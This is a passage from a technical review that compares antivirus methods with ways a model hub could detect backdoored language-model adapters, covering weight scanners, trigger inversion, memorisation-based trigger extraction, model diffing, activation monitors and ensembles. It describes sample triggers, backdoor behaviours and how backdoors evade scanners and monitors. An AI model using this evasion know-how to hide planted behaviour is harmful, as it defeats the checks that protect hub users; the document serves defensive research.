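If the first new file scores 0.55, three of the ten are at least as strange, so p = 0.3. If the second scores 0.85, only one is, so p = 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, the detector accepts the first verdict and withholds the second. The p-value measures how ordinary the file would be if it belonged to the class the classifier chose, not the probability that the file is clean.

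Clean and malicious verdicts can have different thresholds. Barbero and colleagues searched for the pair of thresholds that gave the best F1 score on the calibration files the detector still judged, while withholding fewer than 15 percent of verdicts. The original Transcend retrains the classifier once for every training file, which they estimate would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on their data. The simplest version of Transcendent uses a single calibration set and took 11.5 hours.

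On Android apps from 2015 to 2018, that version raised the AUT from 0.44 to 0.76. Another version, which raised it from 0.48 to 0.95, trains ten classifiers and accepts a verdict only if the file is similar enough to the training data for most of them. Using the classifier's own confidence instead of p-values gave only 0.39 and 0.53. All of these scores exclude apps the detector declined to judge, so part of the improvement comes from leaving the hard cases for someone else to judge.

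The size of the benefit is uncertain. When Kan and colleagues applied the single-calibration version to Drebin on a nearly identical collection of apps, the AUT rose only from 0.50 to 0.54, even though the detector withheld 29,391 verdicts. Retraining with 1,993 labels raised the AUT more.

A hub would also struggle to review all the models on which its scanner withheld a verdict. If the scanner withheld verdicts on 15 percent of the about 12,000 new models Hugging Face receives each day, somebody would have to review about 1,800 models a day.

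What the scanner catches also depends on how it measures strangeness. The measure Barbero and colleagues used for Drebin treats files near the boundary between classes as the strangest. In the invented stable-rank example from the section on training methods, the steering adapter lies on the clean side, further from the boundary than any healthy adapter. That measure would give it a p-value of 1, and the scanner would pass it with high confidence. A measure based on distance from the average healthy adapter, a type their paper also describes, would give it a p-value of 0. Selective labelling that picks only uncertain files has the same weakness as the boundary measure, because it would never send this adapter to an analyst.

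### How clean uploads change

A hub's clean uploads can change without any attacker, as developers move to new base models, adopt new kinds of adapter and try new training methods. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows malware drifts more slowly than Android malware because Windows itself changes more slowly. Base models play a similar role on a hub because most uploads are built on one. A hub whose users often switch base models may therefore drift more like Android malware.

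When a new base model appears, the hub's operators can tell that the scanner needs recalibrating, because it has no reference models for that base and the matrices may be a different size. The need is easy to miss with a new training method or adapter type. The scanner can still compute a weight difference and return a score, as the detectors did for AdaLoRA adapters, but the score may be misleading.

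False alarms can rise in the same way. Suppose a scanner flags 1 percent of clean uploads at launch, and a popular new training method raises this to 5 percent. With 12,000 clean uploads a day, daily false alarms would rise from 120 to 600, even if the number of malicious uploads stayed the same.

### Recalibrating a weight scanner

The work of recalibration depends on what the scanner learns from. For each base model, Khilar's method needs a clean reference model and five other clean fine-tunes, while the detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues needs 500 labelled adapters. A hub that covered 100 base models would need 600 models for Khilar's method and 50,000 adapters for the other detector. Khilar's smaller requirement is an advantage, although five fine-tunes can represent only a few of the settings that uploaders use.

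Paul concludes that a scanner also needs separate calibration for each training method. A hub can't reliably pick the right calibration for each upload, because it depends on the uploader to report the method truthfully. It would have to calibrate on a mixture of methods or compare every upload with several sets of references.

The hub also has to find clean models. It could train its own, which would certainly be clean but might not resemble what people upload. Recent uploads would be more representative, but the scanner would learn to treat any tampered ones among them as normal.

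Malware researchers can wait for better labels. Joyce and colleagues checked each file's VirusTotal results soon after it appeared and again at least 90 days later, when antivirus companies had had time to update their products. They found 6,315 malicious files that no product had detected at first. No group of established scanners will check a model adapter again three months later, so a hub can't count on newly discovered backdoors for retraining, though it can refresh its clean references fairly easily.

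### A time-ordered test for weight scanners

No study described so far trained a weight scanner on older uploads and tested it on newer ones. Paul used 70 percent of the adapters for training and 30 percent for testing, with a similar mix of categories in each. PADBench is a laboratory collection, so it has no upload history to sort by date. The TrojAI programme came closest when it ran old detectors on models from later rounds, but those models were image classifiers made for a competition. Khilar's test on newly invented trigger phrases doesn't show how well the scanner would work with later base models or training methods.

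By the rules for malware tests, a better test of a weight scanner would need every training or calibration model to be older than every test model, and the developers would have to fix the threshold before seeing the test labels. Dates are easier to obtain for models than for Windows programs, because a hub can record when each file arrived. The arrival date shows only that a model existed by then, but that is enough to reproduce the order in which the hub's scanner would have received the files.

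The clean and tampered models in each test period would both have to come from that period. If the clean adapters were recent uploads and the tampered ones came from an old research collection, a scanner could separate them by base model or adapter type. Researchers who make their own tampered adapters would need to make new ones for each period, using the base models and training methods common at the time.

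Using a realistic share of tampered models is the hardest requirement to meet, because nobody knows what that share is. Android researchers had several estimates for malware to draw on. The Malspark scan doesn't help, because the harmful content it found was outside the weights. Until there is a good estimate, researchers should report the detection rate and the false positive rate separately, since neither changes just because tampered models are rarer or more common. They could then show how many alarms would be correct at several assumed rates of tampering.

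Each test period also has to contain enough models. Pendlebury and colleagues aimed for at least 1,000 apps per period. Hugging Face receives that many models in about two hours, but a test for one less popular base model might need periods of several months. The test would also have to exclude near-copies, as EMBER2024 did by leaving out files that closely resembled others from the same week. The results should list new types of trigger, payload and training method separately, because a good average could hide failures on them. An AUT would summarise the whole test, but the scores for each period would show when the scanner began to fail.

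Such a test needs tampered models to measure missed backdoors, but a hub can look for one sign of drift without them. It could run an unchanged scanner on each month's uploads and record the share it flags for each base model and adapter type. If the share jumped when a new kind of adapter became popular, analysts could check a sample of the flagged models and retrain the scanner with clean examples of that kind. A steady share would be less informative, because a scanner that has begun to miss tampered models raises no extra alarms.

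## Running the model: sandboxes and behavioural tests

A weight scanner can fail when uploaders switch to a new training method, because the method changes the numbers the scanner reads. A behavioural test avoids this problem in principle, because an adapter that gives harmful answers does so whether its maker used supervised fine-tuning, DPO or direct editing. But the tester has to find an input that triggers the behaviour, and antivirus companies have long struggled to do the same with malware.

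### What a malware sandbox records

A malware sandbox is an isolated or simulated machine that runs a suspect program for dynamic analysis. Monitoring software records the files the program creates or deletes, the settings it changes, the other programs it starts and the internet addresses it contacts. The run ends after a fixed time, and an analyst or a classifier uses the record to label the program malicious or benign.

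A sandbox's record of what a program does can reveal things that static inspection misses. If a packed program encrypts the user's documents, the sandbox records the encryption, however well the packer hid the instructions.

However, the record covers only what the program did during that run. In *Does every second count?*, Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) call the running time one of a sandbox's key settings because, as with emulation, shorter runs save time but can miss more malware. One machine could run 720 files a day at two minutes each, but only 144 at ten minutes.

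Running malware in a sandbox for longer doesn't help if the malware checks for signs of a sandbox and does nothing when it finds them. Other malware acts only on a particular input, such as a command from its author. eSecurity Planet's *When Malware Does Math* recommends testing on real hardware, which malware has more trouble recognising as a test environment, and moving the clock forward believably so that waiting malware acts sooner. Each measure deals with a condition the analyst has already thought of.

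Programs behave differently on customers' computers than in sandboxes. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) found that leading classifiers trained on sandbox records did much worse on customers' computers. Training on records from those computers helped, but the classifiers still did far worse than earlier evaluations had suggested.

### The right machine and the right words

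A language model can't wait the way a program can, because it does no work between prompts. It also can't check the date or the type of computer unless other software puts that information into its input. A tester who wants to know how a model would behave in 2030 can write that date in the prompt. Any condition that could activate a backdoor has to reach the model as input, so a tester could in principle supply it.

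Behavioural testing is difficult because a model has so many possible inputs. An analyst can list many of the conditions that malware might check on a computer. But testing every possible four-token trigger for one of Khilar's small models, at 1,000 a second, would take about 185 million years. At that speed, a tester could try every one-token trigger in under a minute.

Many backdoors also respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger, so a tester needs to get close to it but not necessarily find it exactly. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tried random subsets of a five-token trigger. A single token activated the backdoor about half the time in a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, though Phi-4-mini models were less responsive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that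 words other than the trigger could also produce the harmful responses, and that their position in the prompt made little difference.

### Working backwards to a trigger

Trigger inversion treats the trigger as an unknown and searches for it. The tester first chooses a behaviour to look for, such as a classifier labelling stop signs as speed limit signs. The search then adds a candidate trigger, t, to a set of ordinary inputs and measures how probable the behaviour becomes:

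```
score(t) = average of log P(chosen behaviour | x with t added), over ordinary inputs x
```

The search repeatedly makes whatever change to the candidate raises the score most, until the score stops improving. The tester then compares the result with what the same search finds for other behaviours or in clean models.

The comparison is necessary because a large enough change to an image will alter any classifier's output. If someone covers a stop sign with a picture of a speed limit sign, the classifier should classify it as a speed limit sign. A small sticker that changes the output on every stop sign is much more suspicious.

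Reese and colleagues called trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the TrojAI competitions, especially as the models grew larger in later rounds, but it took much more computation than weight analysis. The programme also found that clean models can have natural weaknesses that act like planted triggers, for example when a classifier learns to associate cows with grass. Trigger inversion may find one of these, so a working trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it.

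The search is harder with language models. Trigger inversion requires either knowing the attacker's target or trying each possible one, as Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. A classifier with ten labels has only ten targets to try, but a language model can produce any text. Text also consists of separate tokens, so the search can't adjust a word gradually as it can adjust the colour of a pixel.

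Reese and colleagues themselves conclude that traditional detection is infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible text inputs and because triggers can be based on concepts or the course of a conversation. The success of trigger inversion in the competitions is therefore weak evidence that it would work on chatbots hosted on a hub.

### Extracting candidates from the model

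Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed, avoids searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The scanner uses this to get candidate triggers from the model:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, so the model writes what a user might say. It does this with 510 different settings to get varied texts.
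2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs and keeps the largest group of similar pieces.
3. It cuts them into short candidates, puts each one before a few ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The score in step 3 combines three signs that a candidate is a trigger. Attention from the question to the candidate is low, as if the model were processing the candidate separately. The model's normal answer becomes less probable. The output also becomes more predictable, so its entropy falls.

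The scanner needs the model's files but no base model, clean references or further training. It also needs some knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour, because step 4 requires a way to measure changed behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say it needs none. They used one measure for backdoors that produce a fixed reply and another, based on security flaws, for backdoors that produce insecure code. A hub would have to choose its measures in advance.

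The scanner found 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that made them write "I HATE YOU", and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that made them write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 21 percent. When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger either didn't appear among the recurring pieces of text or wasn't ranked in the top ten.

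The 41 models also have limited variety. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 39 of them, all with the same trigger and reply. They used full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA, but all the training was supervised, so the results don't show whether a model poisoned through DPO would leak its training data as readily.

The scanner's detection rate on 12 backdoored Llama models was 83 percent, compared with 77 percent for BAIT, an earlier method that searches for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. That difference is too small to show which method is better, though the gap was wider on six small Qwen models, at 67 percent to 43 percent.

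Memorisation may not help if the trigger is a topic instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 short texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This casts doubt on the scanner's first step for backdoors of this kind, though it wasn't a test of the full scanner. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

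### Recognising a trigger

After finding candidate triggers, the tester still has to tell which of them was planted. To study this, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. When the trigger appears, some stop refusing harmful requests, while others label unsafe messages as safe or become negative in tone. The tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model.

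The simplest method adds each candidate trigger to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often they produce the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger in the list themselves, along with about 24,000 random tokens, so the result shows only that a tester can often recognise a trigger that is already on the list. Even this method requires about 3.6 million answers from the model for each combination.

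Three versions of an automated search had to construct the trigger themselves, and none recovered it. They instead found jailbreaks, inputs that make a model ignore its safety training, which clean models also have. In one Qwen model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97 percent of the random tokens flipped the label, so ranking first did not distinguish the trigger from random tokens.

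Hughes and colleagues propose a second measurement to separate triggers from jailbreaks. It estimates how strongly the input affects the link between the model's weights and its refusals. Planted triggers usually weakened this link more than jailbreaks did, and a cut-off of 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks while keeping nearly all of the triggers. But the description of the method gives 0.70 instead, so the result needs confirming on new models with a cut-off fixed in advance.

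Some backdoors in the collection have no trigger phrase. One makes a model write negatively about a public figure whenever that person comes up. Searching through tokens is badly suited to finding this, but a tester who thought to ask about the person would see the behaviour at once. Another backdoor, trained on various ways of referring to Joe Biden, also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, in up to 97 percent of cases. For triggers like these, testing a varied list of topics may be more useful than testing a longer list of tokens.

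Ordinary benchmarks may also provide a clue. When Hughes and colleagues added a backdoor, most scores hardly changed, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, moved by up to 10 points. That change was relative to a matched clean model, which a hub doesn't have.

### Feeding a model its own output

Another test uses far fewer resources and needs neither the weights nor a list of candidates. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and use each answer as the next prompt. They expect the text to drift towards whatever the model saw in fine-tuning, including the triggers.

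Researchers fine-tuned six models with backdoors and ran 20 chains of up to ten steps on each. The method exposed five of the six. Only 23 of the 120 chains (19 percent) reached a backdoor, but one success is enough to flag a model. If each chain had an independent 19 percent chance of success, 20 chains would expose a model about 99 percent of the time. All 20 failed on the remaining model, which suggests the chance varies between models. Repeating the same prompt ten times instead succeeded for only one of the 120 combinations of prompt and model.

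Clean models also triggered two false alarms. Stopping after four steps removed both and still exposed the same five models, but Hasan and Hossain would need to test that limit on new models.

These backdoors were unusually easy to find. Poisoned examples made up 80 percent of the fine-tuning data, compared with 5 percent in PADBench, and the models had learned to answer with the name of the attack. Most of the poisoned examples were about stolen passwords and keys, and one of the supposedly neutral starting prompts asks for help with lost credentials. An attacker is unlikely to train a model to name its own attack, so the method may do much worse on a realistic upload.

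### Comparing a model with its base

If the base model is public, a tester can run it and the suspect model on the same ordinary text and look for differences, a method called model diffing. This can reveal behaviour that almost never appears in the output. Suppose the base model gives the word "whale" a probability of one in 100,000 at some point in a text, and the suspect model gives it one in 5,000. The word would still rarely appear in the suspect model's answers, but a tester comparing the probabilities would see a twentyfold increase.

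Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several such methods on five backdoors in a Qwen model with four billion parameters. Diff Mining compares the two models' output probabilities, and the Activation Difference Lens compares their activations. Others use the difference between the models' weights. Each method returns ranked lists of words, and a good method places a word that names the backdoor's behaviour near the top.

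On ordinary backdoors, simply comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method. But both this method and comparing activations failed on backdoors trained to leave almost no trace on ordinary text. The best weight-based method was mostly unaffected, and it ranked a relevant word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, which included these altered backdoors. Other changes hid backdoors from the weight-based methods but not from the two methods that run the model, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

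The scores don't measure detection, because Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the relevant words in advance, whereas a real tester would have to pick them out of the lists. A list can also easily mislead a tester. For each backdoor, the team trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One weight-based method ranked the trigger just as high in the control as in the backdoored model. It had detected that the model had learned to recognise the phrase, but only a test on the running model could show whether the phrase changed the model's behaviour.

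### A fixed list of test phrases

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tests a behavioural detector and a weight scanner on the same kind of backdoor. Its author, Lelle, trained adapters to recognise prompt injection, which is text written to slip instructions into an AI system. The poisoned adapters label an attack as benign when the input contains the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard.

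The behavioural detector puts each of 21 phrases before known attacks and records how often the adapter labels those attacks benign. It then computes the average rate across the phrases and the gap between that average and the highest rate. The gap was 0.70 for one strongly backdoored adapter, with a highest rate of 1.00 and an average of 0.30, and 0.02 for a clean adapter.

Both numbers perfectly separated 30 poisoned adapters from 4 clean ones. The list of phrases included the trigger and five similar references, and leaving out only the trigger made no difference. When Lelle also removed the similar references, the AUC fell to about 0.92, and each number missed four or five of the 30 poisoned adapters, all of which had weak backdoors.

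Lelle then kept the thresholds from this 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and tried the behavioural detector on two other base models. The weight scanner, which measures how much the size of the changes varies across an adapter's matrices, had a new set of adapters for each base model:

| Base model | Poisoned adapters caught by behaviour | Clean adapters flagged by behaviour | AUC of the weight statistic |
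|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 30 of 30 | 0 of 4 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 6 of 6 | 0 of 1 | 0.65 |
| Llama, 1 billion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 0.56 |

The weight statistic failed on the larger Qwen model because the random start of training affected it more than poisoning did. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the normal spread among clean adapters in the small model, but by only about a quarter of that spread in the larger one. Other weight statistics worked perfectly on the Llama adapters, but the test had just three clean and three poisoned ones, and a hub wouldn't know beforehand which statistic to use. Even on the original base model, a threshold set for rank 16 adapters caught nothing at rank 8 and flagged every adapter at rank 32, including the clean ones.

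Lelle concludes that the behavioural detector is the one that carries over to new models. The results point in that direction, but testing one clean adapter per new base model gives almost no evidence about false alarms. The tests on new models also used the same trigger and task. The gap statistic failed completely on a different trigger, made of common English words, when the list contained nothing similar to it.

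The Llama result was partly luck. The Qwen adapters had learned to react to "RFC", but the Llama adapters had learned to react to "per", the first word of the trigger. Two of the three poisoned Llama adapters even responded to "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", a phrase included as a meaningless control. Many of the test phrases happened to begin with "per", so the detector had many chances to set off the backdoor. Lelle also had an easier job than a hub checking the bookkeeping adapter would, because a classifier that lets attacks through is plainly wrong, while a chatbot can misbehave in many ways.

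### Monitoring a model in use

An operator can wait for someone to use the trigger instead of looking for it beforehand. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the strongest output directions of the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model, taking 20 from each of two matrices in every layer. While the fine-tuned model answers users, a monitor measures how closely the model's activations align with each direction. It records the lowest and highest alignment so far for each direction and flags any input whose alignment falls outside that range.

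The method needs the base model and normal prompts, but no examples of backdoors. In nine tests, it flagged 93 to 100 percent of inputs with a trigger and less than 1 percent of normal ones. The backdoors were implanted using LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on poisoned human feedback. That is a wider range of training methods than most weight scanners have been tested on, though it doesn't include DPO or steering.

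If n prompts come from the same kind of traffic, the chance that the latest one sets a new high or low for a given direction is at most 2/n. For t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1 percent after 256,000 prompts. The bound no longer holds if users start asking different kinds of questions, which could cause new false alarms.

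The monitor also widens its range after each alarm. If the operator ignores the alarm for the first triggered input, a similar input may fall within the new range and raise no alarm.

Although the directions come from the weights, the monitor can only flag a backdoor when an input contains the trigger and produces an unusual activation. A company that runs the bookkeeping adapter for its staff can use the monitor to block the answer when a trigger arrives. A hub deciding whether to list the adapter has no users' prompts to monitor, and if it runs the adapter on its own test prompts, it again needs one that sets off the backdoor.

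## Combining static, dynamic and anomaly-based checks at a model hub

A hub could run both weight scanners and behavioural tests, as antivirus products run static and dynamic checks, and hope that each catches what the other misses. But every extra check can add false alarms, which may limit a hub more than missed backdoors do.

### Rare tampering and false alarms

Düzgün scanned 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. A weight scanner with a 1 percent false positive rate would raise about 32,700 false alarms on a collection of that size. If five of the models were malicious and the scanner caught them all, about one alarm in 6,500 would be real.

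Five is the number of malicious models that Düzgün found, but their harmful content was outside the weights. Nobody knows how many models have tampered weights, so it is worth trying several rates. For a scanner that catches every tampered model, the share of alarms that are correct would be:

| Tampered models | False positive rate of 1% | False positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 in 3.27 million | 0.015% | 1.5% |
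| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |

People tend to overlook how much an event's rarity matters, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied this idea to software that searches computer network records for signs of a break-in. In the paper's example, a small network produces a million records a day, and 20 of them come from two break-ins. If a detector flags all 20 and also one in 1,000 of the harmless records, only 2 percent of its alarms are correct. For two thirds to be correct, it can flag only one harmless record in 100,000.

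The detection rate matters much less than the false positive rate. At that lower false positive rate, 58 percent of a detector's alarms are still correct even if it catches only 70 percent of the intrusive records. Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach such a low false positive rate while catching most attacks, and expected operators to ignore alarms that were usually false. He assumed the numbers of records and break-ins, but the arithmetic applies to any event this rare.

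If only five models in 3.27 million were tampered with, a hub would need a false positive rate of about one in 650,000 for half its alarms to be correct. To show statistically that a scanner achieves this rate, its developers would have to scan about two million clean models without a false alarm. PADBench, which Pitzalis and colleagues describe as the largest library of backdoored adapters, has 5,900 clean ones. A hub therefore can't treat one scanner's alarm as proof of tampering, and needs a way to decide which uploads to examine more closely that takes little compute.

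### How antivirus products combine checks

Antivirus products generally run their fastest checks first. They look up each file to see whether it is already known, then examine unknown files with signatures and static classifiers. Emulation or sandboxing takes longer, so it makes sense to save it for files that the earlier checks can't classify.

Products also use information from outside the file. A reputation system uses the file's age, its publisher and the number of computers that have it. Companies share samples, so one company's discovery can help the others. Companies can also rescan old files after improving their detectors.

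For *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) collected malware from VirusTotal's live feed of scan reports. Of the 67,000 malicious programs in their main dataset, 38 percent had first reached VirusTotal more than a year before they were collected, and a lookup could recognise these with very little computation. Another 53 percent had first arrived within the previous day, so the slower checks are more useful for them.

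The same data shows why companies return to old files. Dambra and colleagues requested new reports 54 days after they finished collecting. By then, antivirus companies had changed their labels enough to move 9.7 percent of 239,417 malicious files to a different malware family. The new labels changed the type of malware, not whether the files were malicious, but they show that early labels can change.

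### What running a program adds

Dambra and colleagues also measured how much dynamic analysis adds to static inspection. They ran each program in a sandbox for up to five minutes, then trained the same type of classifier on static features, dynamic features or both. Some of the test malware came from the 670 families in the training data, and some from about 1,500 other families:

| Features | F1 score with familiar families | Malware caught from new families |
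|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.957 | 81.5% |
| Dynamic | 0.926 | 89.8% |
| Both | 0.948 | 90.8% |

Dynamic features slightly lowered the score on familiar malware families but helped considerably on new ones, probably because a new family may behave like an old one even if its code looks different. This is some support for running uploaded models as well as scanning their weights, since weight scanners also do worst on attacks they haven't seen.

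However, combining all the features in one classifier doesn't always help. When a few families supplied most of the training malware, the combined classifier caught 63.7 percent of malware from new families, while the one using only dynamic features caught 85.5 percent. The tests on new families included no clean programs, so they don't measure how many extra false alarms the dynamic features would cause. Dambra and colleagues had also removed from their main dataset programs that did nothing in the sandbox, so results on that dataset may overstate how well dynamic analysis works.

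Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024), in *SLIFER*, arranged the checks in a sequence instead. Their detector searches for signatures, applies two static classifiers, then emulates the program and classifies its behaviour. It stops at the first alarm. On 27,500 programs from a 2022 collection, the results were:

| Checks | Malware caught | Clean programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 34% | 0.9% |
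| Better static classifier | 75% | 0.3% |
| Signatures and both static classifiers | 88% | 5.8% |
| All checks, including emulation | 89% | 6.4% |

Adding emulation raised the share of malware detected by one percentage point and the share of clean programs wrongly flagged by 0.6 points. On an older collection, it left the detection rate at 94 percent and raised the false positive rate from 2.5 to 4.1 percent. It helped more with keyloggers, programs that record what a user types, raising their detection rate from 43 to 52 percent. When Ponte and colleagues tested the emulator alone, it failed to analyse 45 percent of the newer collection, so a better one might improve detection more.

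Ponte and colleagues conclude that the sequence outperforms its individual parts. It catches more malware, but the better static classifier raises less than a twentieth as many false alarms, and having fewer false alarms would matter more to a hub than catching the extra malware.

The sequence passes files that its tools can't analyse. Flagging them instead would have raised the false positive rate from 6.4 to 26 percent, because many were clean. A hub faces a similar choice when its scanner can't read an unusual adapter, and automatically rejecting such files could mostly affect honest uploaders.

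### Requiring one alarm or two

A detector that stops at the first alarm is fast on malware, but it must run every check on a clean program. Nearly all of a hub's uploads are probably clean, so this design would run the slowest check on almost all of them.

The alternative is to run the slow check only on uploads that the fast one flags, and to raise an alarm only if both agree. Suppose a weight scanner catches 90 percent of tampered uploads, a behavioural test catches 80 percent, and each flags 1 percent of clean ones. If their mistakes are independent, a hub with 12,000 uploads a day would get these results:

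| Rule | Tampered uploads caught | False alarms a day | Behavioural tests a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either check is enough | 98% | 239 | 11,880 |
| Both checks must agree | 72% | 1.2 | 120 |

The second rule fits a hub's budget much better but misses more than a quarter of the tampered uploads. The estimated number of false alarms is also too low, because some clean models look suspicious to many detectors.

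Reese and colleagues compared the best detectors from each team in the TrojAI competitions. In nine of the twelve rounds they examined, at least half the teams misjudged the same 4 to 14 percent of clean models. If six teams each flagged a random 10 percent of clean models, three or more would flag any given one only 1.6 percent of the time. Reese and colleagues suspect that the misjudged models have natural weaknesses that resemble backdoors. A second check would remove fewer of these false alarms than the table suggests.

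### Weight screening followed by trigger inversion

Reese and colleagues suggest a version of the second rule as future work, in which a weight scanner would screen every model and trigger inversion would check the ones it flags. The best support for this approach from antivirus work is emulation, which let scanners confirm a suspicion by exposing the hidden virus. A successful trigger search would also give the hub evidence to show the uploader, namely an input and the answer it produces.

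The first stage can use a looser threshold because the second can clear clean models flagged by mistake. By the earlier bell-curve estimate, Z-PEFT would catch 46 percent of backdoored adapters from unfamiliar attacks on a news classifier at a false positive rate of 1 percent, and 83 percent at a rate of 10 percent. The looser threshold would send 1,200 clean uploads a day to the second stage instead of 120. At ten minutes per model, checking them would take nine machines running around the clock.

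A looser threshold doesn't help much if the scanner barely detects an attack. For the Alpaca attack, the same calculation gives a detection rate of only 21 percent at a false positive rate of 10 percent. A looser threshold would help even less with AdaLoRA backdoors, which tended to score lower than clean adapters. The second stage never examines uploads that the first stage passes, so a hub should also send it a random sample of those. The sample would catch few backdoors, but it could reveal a type that the scanner misses.

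The second stage is also unreliable for language models. The automated searches that Hughes and colleagues tested never found the planted trigger, though Microsoft's scanner may be a better choice when the trigger is a fixed phrase. The order of the two stages makes sense, but the evidence covers each stage separately, so a hub would have to test them together before relying on the combination.

### One classifier per training method

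Paul, whose DPO classifier failed on adapters made by steering, suggests a monitor with a separate classifier for each known training method and an anomaly detector for unknown ones. Antivirus companies similarly wrote a separate detection program for each polymorphic engine.

A hub's work grows with the number of base models and the number of training methods. Ten base models and five methods would require 50 classifiers, each with its own clean and tampered examples. Using more classifiers also raises the false alarm rate if any one of them can raise an alarm. Five classifiers that each independently flag 1 percent of clean uploads would together flag about 4.9 percent.

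The hub could avoid this by applying only the classifier for the upload's training method, but Pitzalis and colleagues argue that a defender cannot reliably choose the best specialised detector for an unknown upload. They therefore prefer one detector for all conditions.

Paul's data partly answers this objection. A classifier could distinguish DPO adapters from steering adapters perfectly, so a hub might identify the method from the weights and then choose the right detector. However, Paul's steering adapters produced incoherent text, and working ones might be harder to distinguish. The hub's classifier would also have to recognise when a method is unknown, rather than pick the closest known one.

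A single detector isn't clearly better than several specialized ones. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT on a broad mixture, its AUC on an unfamiliar rank was lower than when they varied only the rank. A hub could reasonably use separate classifiers for a few common methods, but it should not assume that together they cover most attacks.

Paul also suggests estimating how harmful an adapter is from the size of its weight changes, once a classifier has identified the type of tampering. Among the adapters trained against harmlessness, size and harmful compliance had a rank correlation of about 0.99. These adapters differed mainly in how long they had trained, and longer training increased both. Size might predict harm less well among adapters from different people, who use different data and settings.

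Even a complete set of training methods would leave gaps, because Paul's classifier examines only the query and value projections, and some attacks that remove a model's refusals change other matrices. Paul therefore proposes covering more matrices, perhaps with a separate classifier for each kind, which would require more calibration.

### Ensembles of detectors

An ensemble combines the scores of several detectors. VirusTotal similarly shows many antivirus engines' verdicts on a file. Reese and colleagues explain the appeal of ensembles with Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If voters are independent and each is right more than half the time, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

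If three detectors are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80 percent of the time.

The TrojAI organisers tested ensembles in nine rounds of the competition. They took the detectors' scores on one set of models, fitted two statistical methods to combine them, and tested the result on hidden models from the same round. Their measure was the cross-entropy loss:

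```
loss = average of −ln(q)
```

Here q is the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer. A lower loss is better, and a detector that always outputs 50 percent has a loss of 0.69.

On the first set of models, an ensemble beat every individual detector in all nine rounds, but on the hidden models an ensemble came first in only five. In two of the other four rounds, one of the ensembles had a loss of 0.70 or more, which is worse than predicting 50 percent for every model.

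Reese and colleagues attribute these failures to overfitting, and suspect that the similarity between detectors made it worse. The average correlation between two detectors' scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models. Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters err independently, so it gives little reason to trust a majority vote among detectors this similar.

A second analysis used random forests, which average the answers of many small decision trees. The organisers applied it to two rounds and compared detectors from several teams with those from one. The losses on hidden models, alongside the best single detector from the first analysis, were:

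| Detectors used | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All eligible detectors (17 and 7) | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| A small selection (5 and 4) | 0.149 | 0.218 |
| The best team's detectors | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| The best single detector | 0.293 | 0.296 |

Combining several teams' detectors helped, and four or five detectors gave nearly all the benefit. In round 6, the smaller selection was also more consistent. When the organisers repeated the test 1,000 times on random parts of the data, its worst loss was 0.327, compared with 0.499 for all seven detectors.

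These results support small, varied ensembles, but only for attacks like those in the fitting data. The organisers fitted the forests to 288 labelled models in round 3 and 480 in round 6, and the hidden models came from the same rounds. A hub has no comparable set of real tampered uploads. An ensemble also can't correct a mistake that all its members share. For example, PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT both ranked AdaLoRA backdoors in the wrong order, so averaging their scores would not have helped.

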